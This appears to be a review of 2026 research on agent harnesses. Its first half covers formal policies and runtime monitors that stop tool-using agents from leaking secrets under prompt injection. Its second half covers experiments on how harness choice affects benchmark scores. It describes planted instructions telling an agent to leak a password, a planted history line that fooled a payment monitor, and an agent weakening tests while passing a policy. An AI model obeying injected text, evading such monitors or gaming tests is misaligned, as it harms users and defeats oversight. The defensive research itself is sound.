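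### One policy as a state machine

A harness can enforce the policy "after an agent reads a secret file, it may not send data to the network" with two states, clean and exposed.

| State | Read a secret file | Send to the network | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | allow, move to exposed | allow | allow |
| exposed | allow | block | allow |

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts also posts status reports to an issue tracker, and the code contains a malicious comment with an instruction to include a password in a report.

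| Step | Proposed call | State before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | clean | allow |
| 2 | read `.env`, which holds a database password | clean | allow |
| 3 | write the test results and the password to `report.txt` | exposed | allow |
| 4 | upload `report.txt` | exposed | block |

Calls 1 and 4 are identical, so a rule that takes only the current call as input must allow both or block both. Allowing them lets the password leave the machine, and blocking them stops the agent from posting a harmless report. Banning all access to `.env` would prevent the breach, but the tests may need the password. A filter that opened `report.txt` could find the password in this case, though probably not if the agent had encoded it first.

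A proof by induction shows that the state machine works for trajectories of any length. At every step, if the agent has read a secret file, the machine is in the exposed state. This holds at the start, when the agent has read nothing. Every call preserves it, because reading a secret file moves the machine to exposed and no call moves it back to clean. The machine blocks every send in the exposed state, so no send can follow a secret read.

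### Four ways to check such a property

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. The methods differ mainly in how much must be available before the agent acts.

In model checking, a program explores every reachable state of a finite model and returns the path to a bad state if it finds one. The property to check is usually a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order such as "no send after a secret read". The policy above has only two states and three kinds of call, so it is trivial to check this way. Larger models are harder because each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and 30 such facts give about a billion.

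Static analysis examines code or a workflow graph without running it. In a fixed workflow, it could search for a path from "read `.env`" to "upload". In an ordinary agent loop, the model can pick any tool at any step, so such a path nearly always exists and a warning about it is of little use.

Theorem proving derives the property from definitions, as in the induction above, and can cover infinitely many cases. The survey ranks it highest for assurance but finds it only in work on agents that produce code.

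Runtime monitoring checks each action just before it executes. It needs no prior plan, which suits agents that plan as they go, but it can only use what has happened so far. The survey calls it the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Of the 38 studies, 15 cover checks made before a run begins, mostly on finite workflows that exist in advance, and eight cover checks at runtime.

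All four methods need a formal statement of what the agent may do, and Dantas and colleagues consider this requirement the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Models usually produce valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A checker would accept a valid translation with the wrong meaning and verify the agent against the wrong requirements.

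Enforcement has a drawback, which the survey calls the "verifier tax". In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. The safety mechanism worked, but liveness failed. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low. When three of them later repeated their search, they found ten eligible studies that the original had missed.

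### ActGov: execution history as a finite record

The state machine reduces the whole history to one fact, whether the agent has read a secret. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply this idea to policies with many such facts. Their system stands between an agent and its tools. For each proposed call, it computes

r_i = α_R(τ, perm, H_i, c_i),

where τ is the user's task, perm is the set of permissions that the task grants, H_i is the history before step i, and c_i is the proposed call. The function α_R turns these into r_i, a set of records that can take only a limited number of values.

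Some records come directly from structured data, such as whether a request for the user's approval is still open. Others require interpreting text, and a language model fills these in by choosing from a fixed list, for example whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. The remaining records combine earlier ones with AND, OR and NOT.

ActGov's policy has three layers. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources the task needs. Hard invariants apply to every task, such as a ban on outbound actions that derive from injected text. Procedural obligations set conditions for doubtful cases, such as when an action's target is unclear. ActGov runs a call only if it is within the permissions and violates no rule.

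A language model drafts the rules from tool specifications, harmless tasks and past failures. The solver Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, then looks for a permitted combination of records for which the policy's verdict violates a security requirement. If Z3 finds one, the rules go back for revision, and if it shows that none exists, the policy has passed for every permitted combination. The secret-file policy would need only two records, which state whether the agent has read a secret and whether the call sends data out. These have four possible combinations, and Z3 would check whether the policy allows the call when both are true. Drafting and checking happen before deployment, so ActGov only has to look up the verdict at runtime.

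The tests used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent's tools return, such as emails. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defence. ActGov's effect on task completion varied widely. On AgentDyn without attacks, Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of tasks with or without ActGov, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0% with it.

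The policies transferred badly. With rules learned on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks. No attack succeeded, but an agent allowed to do so little gives attackers few opportunities. Z3's result covers only whether the policy ever allows something forbidden, so it doesn't distinguish this policy from a useful one.

The proof also assumes that the records are correct. If the language model in α_R labels an attacker's account number as "from the user", the verified policy will correctly evaluate a false record. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that confining the model to small classification tasks limits such errors. The low attack rates on these benchmarks are experimental evidence for that claim, which the proof does not cover.

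### Tether: a policy language with proofs for any length

Once the agent reads a secret, the two-state machine blocks every upload for the rest of the session, including uploads of files unrelated to the secret. The policy language in *Tether* avoids this by labeling files as well as the agent.

Labels are ordered, for example Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. The security state is S = ⟨𝒯, 𝒫, σ⟩. The context taint 𝒯 is the most restrictive label among the data the agent has taken in, 𝒫 is the agent's privilege level (user or administrator), and σ gives the label of each file or network address. Eleven abstract actions change this state in fixed ways. Reading a file raises 𝒯 to at least the file's label. Copying a file gives the copy the original's label and leaves 𝒯 unchanged, because the contents never enter the model's context. A simplified upload rule allows a file to be uploaded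 only if its label is Public.

In the example from the paper, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so the second upload violates the rule. Copying the inventory through temporary files first gives the same result, because each copy passes the label on. The agent can still upload other public files.

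If any matching rule denies an action, the action fails, even if other rules allow it. A policy can also `require` another policy, whose denials no local rule can override. Sistla and colleagues proved these facts about the language in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof.

An author can then ask whether a particular policy ever permits a bad state. If exec_Π(S_0, ā) is the state that results from running a sequence of actions ā under policy Π from the initial state S_0, and ψ_bad describes the bad states, the theorem to prove is

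∀ā, ¬ψ_bad(exec_Π(S_0, ā)).

This means that no sequence of actions, of any length, leads to a bad state. The proof is by induction on the sequence, as it was for two states. A language model writes the proof or proposes a counterexample, and nobody has to trust the model because Lean checks the result.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the run starts without any, and another is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. Testing could not establish either property for all sequences, and a person reading 24 rules with many exceptions could easily miss a gap.

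### Monitoring recorded attacks

Proofs about a policy do not show how well it would separate attacks from ordinary work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded trajectories without running any agent. They used AgentDojo's published runs and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one.

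They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time. Each rule requires earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. An existing monitor, MonPoly, then replayed the trajectories.

| Recorded runs | Number | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
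| AgentDojo, benign runs of GPT-4o | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it.

The study reports how often benign runs trigger alarms, but not precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, which depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack and the rest were benign, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking.

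This is largely because none of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs records an approval, so the condition "unless someone approved it earlier" is never true. The payment rule therefore raises an alarm at every payment, which a list of keywords could do without any logic. In the banking tasks, where ordinary users also make payments, the rules flagged 79.2% of benign runs.

Better extraction wouldn't help, because the user in AgentDojo sends a single message at the start and can't approve anything later. In 52.5% of 1,980 trajectories from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with a simulated user, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

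False alarms fell where the trajectories did record relevant history. A narrower rule for banking raised an alarm only if a payment's recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut alarms on benign runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign banking runs from all models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

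An attacker can write to this history too. When the researchers planted one line that made the attacker's account look like an earlier recipient, 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs no longer triggered the alarm. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had requested, and none of the planted lines worked any more. The two rules give identical detections and false alarms on the original data, so a benchmark without this attack would not show that the second rule is stronger.

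Kekatos and colleagues propose that harnesses record twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and whether the source is trusted. The three attack collections they examined have no clock times, so they had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours". These tests show that the logic can express such rules, but not how well the rules would work in practice.

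### What the proofs leave out

Tether's theorems are about abstract actions such as "copy", while an agent runs shell commands. A command can copy a file with `cp`, through a chain of programs, or by a direct transfer inside the operating system's kernel. Tether infers the abstract action from the system calls it observes. If it missed one of these methods, the copy would keep the label Public and the monitor would allow the upload, even though every theorem would still be true. Sistla and colleagues call this dependence on correct inference the "semantic contract". They test it with randomly generated workflows but don't prove it.

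*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly states the same dependence for another kind of model, a Petri net, which represents a system's state by tokens that move between places. The paper's safety proof applies to the running system only if four assumptions hold. One fails if the interface records a call that deletes the production database as a deletion of the test copy, and another fails if the agent bypasses the controller by reaching the deployment service from a shell.

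Such errors are easy to make. Kekatos and colleagues at first recognised approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched tools for the chat service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. On STAC, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof flagged the same 347 chains as the original, because the algorithm had not been the problem.

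A policy can also fail to express what its author wanted. Tether's guarantee about Secret data covers only files labeled Secret, and the policy's author assigns labels by file name or pattern. A password pasted into `notes.txt` therefore has whatever label the author gave to ordinary files. In the two-state policy, the author must also decide whether "network" includes the model provider. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the next model call after the agent reads `.env` sends the file's contents off the machine, because the harness resends the history. The author has to exempt the provider or accept that the agent stops after every secret read, and either version of the policy has a valid proof.

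None of these properties covers the quality of the agent's work. An agent that weakens the three tests in the auth.ts session reads no secret and sends nothing, so it satisfies the policy at every step. Sistla and colleagues give a similar example, malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. According to Meng and colleagues, a proof that covers the agent, harness and environment together is an open problem. Even such a proof would need a formal statement of what a correct repair is, and for most programming tasks the closest thing available is a set of tests.

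## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Proofs about a policy deal with what an agent cannot do. Someone choosing a harness also wants to know how much work the agent will complete in it, which requires an experiment. The simplest experiment runs one model in two harnesses and compares the scores, but the result may not hold for other models. Most recent studies therefore use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks.

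### The crossed design and the interaction residual

Suppose two models each run in two harnesses and get these (invented) scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

On average, model A scores five points more than model B, and models score five points more in harness 1 than in harness 2. If nothing else mattered, A in harness 1 would score 67.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 72.5. It scores 80, and the extra 7.5 points are the interaction residual. The residual measures how well a model and a harness suit each other beyond what their averages predict. For the score Q_mh of model m in harness h, it is

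I_mh = Q_mh − Q_m· − Q_·h + Q_··,

where a dot stands for an average over that position. In words, take the cell, subtract its row mean and its column mean, and add the grand mean. For A in harness 1 this gives 80 − 70 − 70 + 67.5 = +7.5, and for B in harness 1 it gives 60 − 65 − 70 + 67.5 = −7.5.

In this table the residuals are larger than the average effects, so the ranking of the models depends on the harness. Model A leads model B by 20 points in harness 1 and trails it by 10 in harness 2. A residual also depends on which other models and harnesses are in the table, because they change the means.

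### Three studies that find large effects

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that when models have similar ability, the harness often affects scores on long tasks more than the model does. To test this, they built three harnesses and ran three models twice in each on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness resends the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one summarises old steps, offers fewer tools and retries some failed calls. The full one also has the model check its own work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved.

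| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5.0. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps or broke something that had worked. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had run no tests. It also used fewer tokens than the minimal one with every model, so extra computation doesn't explain its higher scores.

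The researchers count six cases where the ranking reversed, out of nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one problem in one of the two runs.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven existing harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 274 general tasks such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from applicants. Programs graded the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The difference was 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, an open-source harness. In the Goose runs the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly all to a tool for reading files. Other models in Goose read text files through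 the shell.

Qwen's residual in Goose, calculated from the published scores, is about −24. Qwen's very low scores in Goose and in a harness called Nanobot pull down its mean, which raises its residuals in the other harnesses. Its residual in OpenClaw is about +4, even though it scored higher in four other harnesses. Without Qwen, the harnesses look much more alike. Averaged over the other nine models, six of the seven harnesses score between 66.4 and 67.6, and only Nanobot is clearly lower, at 63.0.

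*Harness-Bench* also tests whether choosing a harness for each model improves results. The researchers found the harness that worked best for each model on some of the tasks, then tested that pairing on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but changed the mean score by at most 0.14 points. Much of the apparent fit between models and harnesses therefore didn't carry over to new tasks.

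Li and colleagues compared 66 configurations in the experiments that exposed PI's missing time limit and the OpenHands rule against repeated failures. They paired four harnesses with five models on three benchmarks, and added Codex with GPT and Claude Code with Claude. The clearest reversal is on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
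|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude led GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30.16 points in PI. Models did not reliably perform best in their own company's harness. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but it solved five fewer Terminal-Bench tasks there than in OpenHands. GPT never scored highest in Codex. Spending more did not reliably improve results either. GPT cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

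Kimi K3 was the only model that did best in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks. When the output limit cuts off a reply, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue, while PI ends the run. A broken connection to the model's provider also cut off a reply in 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures and attribute them to the harness, arguing that a sturdier one would have recovered. That is reasonable for a user choosing a product, but it makes the score depend partly on how well the connection worked that day.

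### Three studies that find small effects on success

Li and colleagues and *Harness-Bench* counted only one run of each task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some of the differences these studies found would have appeared even without a change of harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on 447 others. They gave the agents no web access because many had looked up the official fix in early runs.

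Rerunning the hard problems with nothing changed typically flipped 13% of the results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The difference was this small even though Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much text in standing instructions and tool definitions.

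A single run can mislead, as the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show. In the first run, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han did find larger effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is again the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue a reply that reaches the limit, and OpenCode doesn't. In 34 OpenCode runs the last reply reached the limit, and 33 of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

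Costs varied more than success rates. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable gain. A lighter harness isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text per call but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

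*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far larger difference between harnesses in token use than in pass rate. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the pass rate was 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. With MiniMax M2.5, it was 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, for example 1,147,740 against 28,142 with Qwen.

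The 40-fold figure is probably an artefact of how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's total for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low because a harness normally resends its instructions and the history with every call, and even mini-SWE-agent's opening instructions take more than 800 tokens in Liu and Han's measurements. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total reported by the program itself, and they list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. In *Harness-Bench*, which counted the tokens of all calls to the model's interface, OpenCode averaged only a third more tokens per task than Goose (331,000 against 249,000). The models and tasks were different, but that probably wouldn't shrink a real 40-fold gap so much.

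METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR uses its own general-purpose harnesses, so sceptics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would produce longer horizons. In February 2026 METR reported a test of this. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and a harness called Triframe. In Triframe, several model calls propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action runs.

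Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the harness it was compared with. METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the second comparison leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness. Both harnesses in each pair had the same token budget. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the estimate barely changed.

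The test was somewhat unfavourable to Claude Code and Codex. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses seemed stronger for that model. METR's tasks also run without a user, whereas people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, such as committing its changes to Git.

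### Runs that end cleanly and still fail

A low score can mean that the agent did the work badly or never delivered any. *When Agents Fail*, which defines a harness by six interfaces, also reports the largest of these experiments, with 52,168 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues ran four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks, and repeated every task four times with the same tool permissions and resource limits.

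They measure delivery with the valid completion rate. An attempt counts as a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether or not the result is correct. With |T| tasks and R repetitions,

VCR = (1 / (|T| · R)) · Σ U_ir,

where U_ir is 1 if repetition r of task i is a valid completion and 0 otherwise. If an agent attempts 45 problems four times each, and 162 of the 180 attempts end normally with a readable patch, the rate is 90%, even if none of the patches works.

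A run can end cleanly and fail because the usual stopping rule, a reply without a tool call, says nothing about correctness. A model that gives up early or misunderstands the task still ends normally. Kimi K2.7 did this on a large scale on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that continues over several simulated days:

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Mean score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100.0% | 12.0 |
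| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

In 40.5% of the Pi runs, at least one of Kimi's replies contained reasoning about a next action but no tool call and no visible text. These runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so such replies probably don't explain Kimi's low score in Pi. The cause of the low scores in Codex and Pi remains unclear. In DeepAgents, almost a third of Kimi's score came from attempts that were not valid completions. Such attempts can still add to the score because an agent can finish much of a task before its run breaks off.

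Zhang and colleagues also calculate interaction residuals for the valid completion rate. For Kimi in Codex, the residual varies widely by benchmark, from −17.6 points on SWE-bench problems to +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. The average over six benchmarks is +0.1, which on its own would suggest an ordinary pairing.

Some differences in task scores were also very large. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 averaged 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in Pi. On 45 SWE-bench problems, the same model averaged 62.8% in OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex. Each figure is the mean of four attempts at every task, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

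In *MedicalHarness*, too, much of the difference between harnesses comes from whether the agent delivers an answer at all. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. For two kinds of task, calculating clinical scores and finding facts in long patient histories, they measured how often an agent gave an answer separately from how good the answers were. For a given model, the share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

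### Dividing up the variation

The repeated runs in *MedicalHarness* make it possible to estimate what share of the variation in scores comes from each source. Wang and colleagues write the average score of model m in harness h on run σ as

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ.

Here μ is the grand mean, α_m is how far the model's average lies from it, and β_h is the same for the harness. γ_mh is the interaction residual, calculated from scores averaged over the repeated runs, and ε_mhσ is how far a single run's score lies from that average. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of the last four terms, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation. In the invented table at the start, the model and harness effects are ±2.5 and the residuals are ±7.5, so the interaction accounts for 7.5² / (2.5² + 2.5² + 7.5²), or 82%, of the variation.

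In the medical tasks, the model accounts for 58% of the variation, the harness and the interaction between them for 12% each, and reruns for 18%. The same calculation on the nine average scores in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* gives about 88% for the harness and 3% for the model. The rest is interaction mixed with leftover variation between runs.

These percentages apply only to the particular models and harnesses in each experiment. Adding one very weak model would raise the model's share, and adding one broken harness would raise the harness's. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variance from changing the harness to the variance from changing the model. On questions about long patient histories, it was 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with only their three main models, so leaving out two models changed which factor mattered more.

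### Why the results disagree

The two groups of studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and Han find almost no average difference between good harnesses but large effects in some pairings, and *Harness-Bench* shows a similar pattern when Qwen and Nanobot are excluded. Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining disagreement.

A model's strength is a poor explanation for how much its results depend on the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores vary less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that weaker models would depend more on the harness before collecting data, and had to reject it. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest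 Anthropic model in the test, had the largest gap between harnesses, at 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct baseline also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may account for part of the gap. Li and colleagues also found a large effect in a strong model, with Claude Opus 5 solving between 19 and 36 of 63 tasks depending on the harness.

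Whether the harness matters more than the model depends at least partly on how much the models differ from one another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* used three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4, so switching models could hardly make much difference. The paper explicitly limits its thesis that the harness matters more to such cases. *Harness-Bench* supports the thesis within that limit. Seven of its ten models average between 65.8 and 67.7 over all harnesses, and a user choosing among those seven would usually change the score more by switching harness than by switching model. The differences between models don't explain why changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points in one study and hardly at all in another.

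The harnesses themselves explain much of that. Liu and Han compared finished products, while *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* compared a deliberately bare harness with two improved versions. The bare harness lacked ordinary error handling, so simplicity wasn't its only problem; mini-SWE-agent is also simple, and it keeps up with Claude Code. A harness may also do badly only because of a poor connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-Bench*, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The largest gaps with a known cause have similar origins: a tool the model relies on but the harness lacks, a command without a time limit, or a reply that the harness doesn't prompt the model to continue. These are defects in how two programs fit together, and a developer could repair most of them without changing the overall design.

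The type of task explains only part of the disagreement. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness and its interaction explain 40% of the variation on long patient histories, compared with 24% on average. But when Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than two points between any two harnesses. Results also differ within SWE-bench problems, where Liu and Han mostly find small effects while *When Agents Fail* finds some very large ones. Both tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode on 45 problems, though not necessarily the same ones, with similar pass rates of 24.4% and 22.2%. The large effects in *When Agents Fail* come mainly from MiniMax and Kimi, which Liu and Han didn't test.

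Many of the studies are too small to distinguish real differences from chance. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two single runs on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the comparison detects a difference of about five points four times in five. If Terminal-Bench results vary as much between runs as theirs do, a rerun would change the result on about eight of Li and colleagues' 63 tasks. Chance could then easily explain Claude's five-task lead over GPT in OpenHands, but not GPT's 19-task lead in PI. *Harness-Bench* has more tasks, but it compares single runs of seven harnesses, and the best of seven runs will score higher than the worst even if all the harnesses are equally good.

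Small samples weaken the negative results too. In Vats and Golev's experiment with MiniMax, the 95% interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favor, so the result is weak evidence that the choice of harness doesn't matter. Liu and Han's larger set is much stronger evidence, because its intervals are narrow enough to rule out big differences for most pairings.

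Unequal token budgets probably explain little. METR matched token budgets and found no clear difference between harnesses, while *When Agents Fail* matched its resource limits and found large differences. Limits on the number of steps may matter more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* allowed 50 steps per problem, and agents in its minimal harness often ran out, while Liu and Han allowed 300. A harness that wastes steps does more harm under a tight limit, but nobody has rerun the 50-step experiment with a higher limit. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands after 40 turns but gave OpenCode only a time limit. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns, but most of those runs failed anyway.

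### Harness Cards

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark score for an agent come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the harness that produced it. The card has seven parts:

| Part | What the card would disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | where actions run, sandboxing, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps |
| Tool | available tools, how the harness describes them, error messages, which errors it retries |
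| Context | size limit, compaction, retrieval, lasting memory, caching |
| Scheduling | the agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback |
| Observability | logs, trajectories and checkpoints, and whether others can audit failures afterwards |
| Verification | validation of outputs, self-checks, test runs, examination of the final patch |
| Governance | permissions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, points of human approval |

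Such a card would have shown some of the causes above in advance. PI's missing time limit belongs under Execution, and the rule that ends an OpenHands run after repeated failures belongs under Scheduling. A reader could also have seen from the card that two harnesses in the same comparison had different web tools.

But a description can't show how much each difference matters, so the researchers recommend either running all models in one fixed harness or testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. A fixed harness gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness. Li and colleagues' results for Claude and GPT show how much the ranking can change in another one.

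The card's list of required details also omits how a harness counts tokens and how much the score changes when the same agent runs again. Knowing how tokens were counted would have cast doubt on the 40-fold figure much sooner. Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun beside every reported difference between harnesses. A rerun costs as much as the original run but needs no new software.

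## Experiments that change one part of a harness

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness and changed one part at a time to find out which parts affect its results (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*). They varied how the harness shortens its history, whether the model keeps a written plan, and which tools it has. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion) on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

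Five ways of handling the history, each tested under four context limits, make 20 settings. One more setting removes planning, and another removes every general tool except a shell. Testing these 22 settings with four models on two benchmarks gives 176 combinations, each run once per task.

### Compaction keeps runs from breaking off

The simplest strategy does nothing, so a run ends with an error when its history outgrows the context window. Elision replaces old tool outputs with short stubs. A variant saves the originals and gives the model a tool to recall them. Summarisation has the model condense older messages. The staged strategy combines elision, recall and summarisation. It starts eliding when the history fills 60% of the usable window and summarises only if the history still exceeds 85%.

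The table shows how many percentage points the four active strategies gained over doing nothing, averaged over the models.

| Context limit (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The gain shrinks because fewer runs overflow. Without compaction, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000. No runs overflowed with any of the four active strategies.

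The trajectories support this explanation. In a 32,000-token context window, typical runs without compaction lasted 20 to 30 turns and ended while the model was still looking for the faulty code. With compaction, agents did much the same things at any given turn, but typical runs lasted 50 to 180 turns, which gave them time to finish. The largest Nemotron solved 6.4% of SWE-bench problems at 32,000 tokens without compaction and 58.4% with summarisation, almost as many as the 59.8% it solved without compaction in a window four times as large.

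The active strategies had similar success rates but different costs. The staged strategy was cheapest on average at every limit. Stubs need no extra model call and often free enough space to avoid a summary. Starting early also keeps the history short, so each call costs less. On Terminal-Bench at 64,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron cost $1.16 per task with the staged strategy and $2.11 with elision alone.

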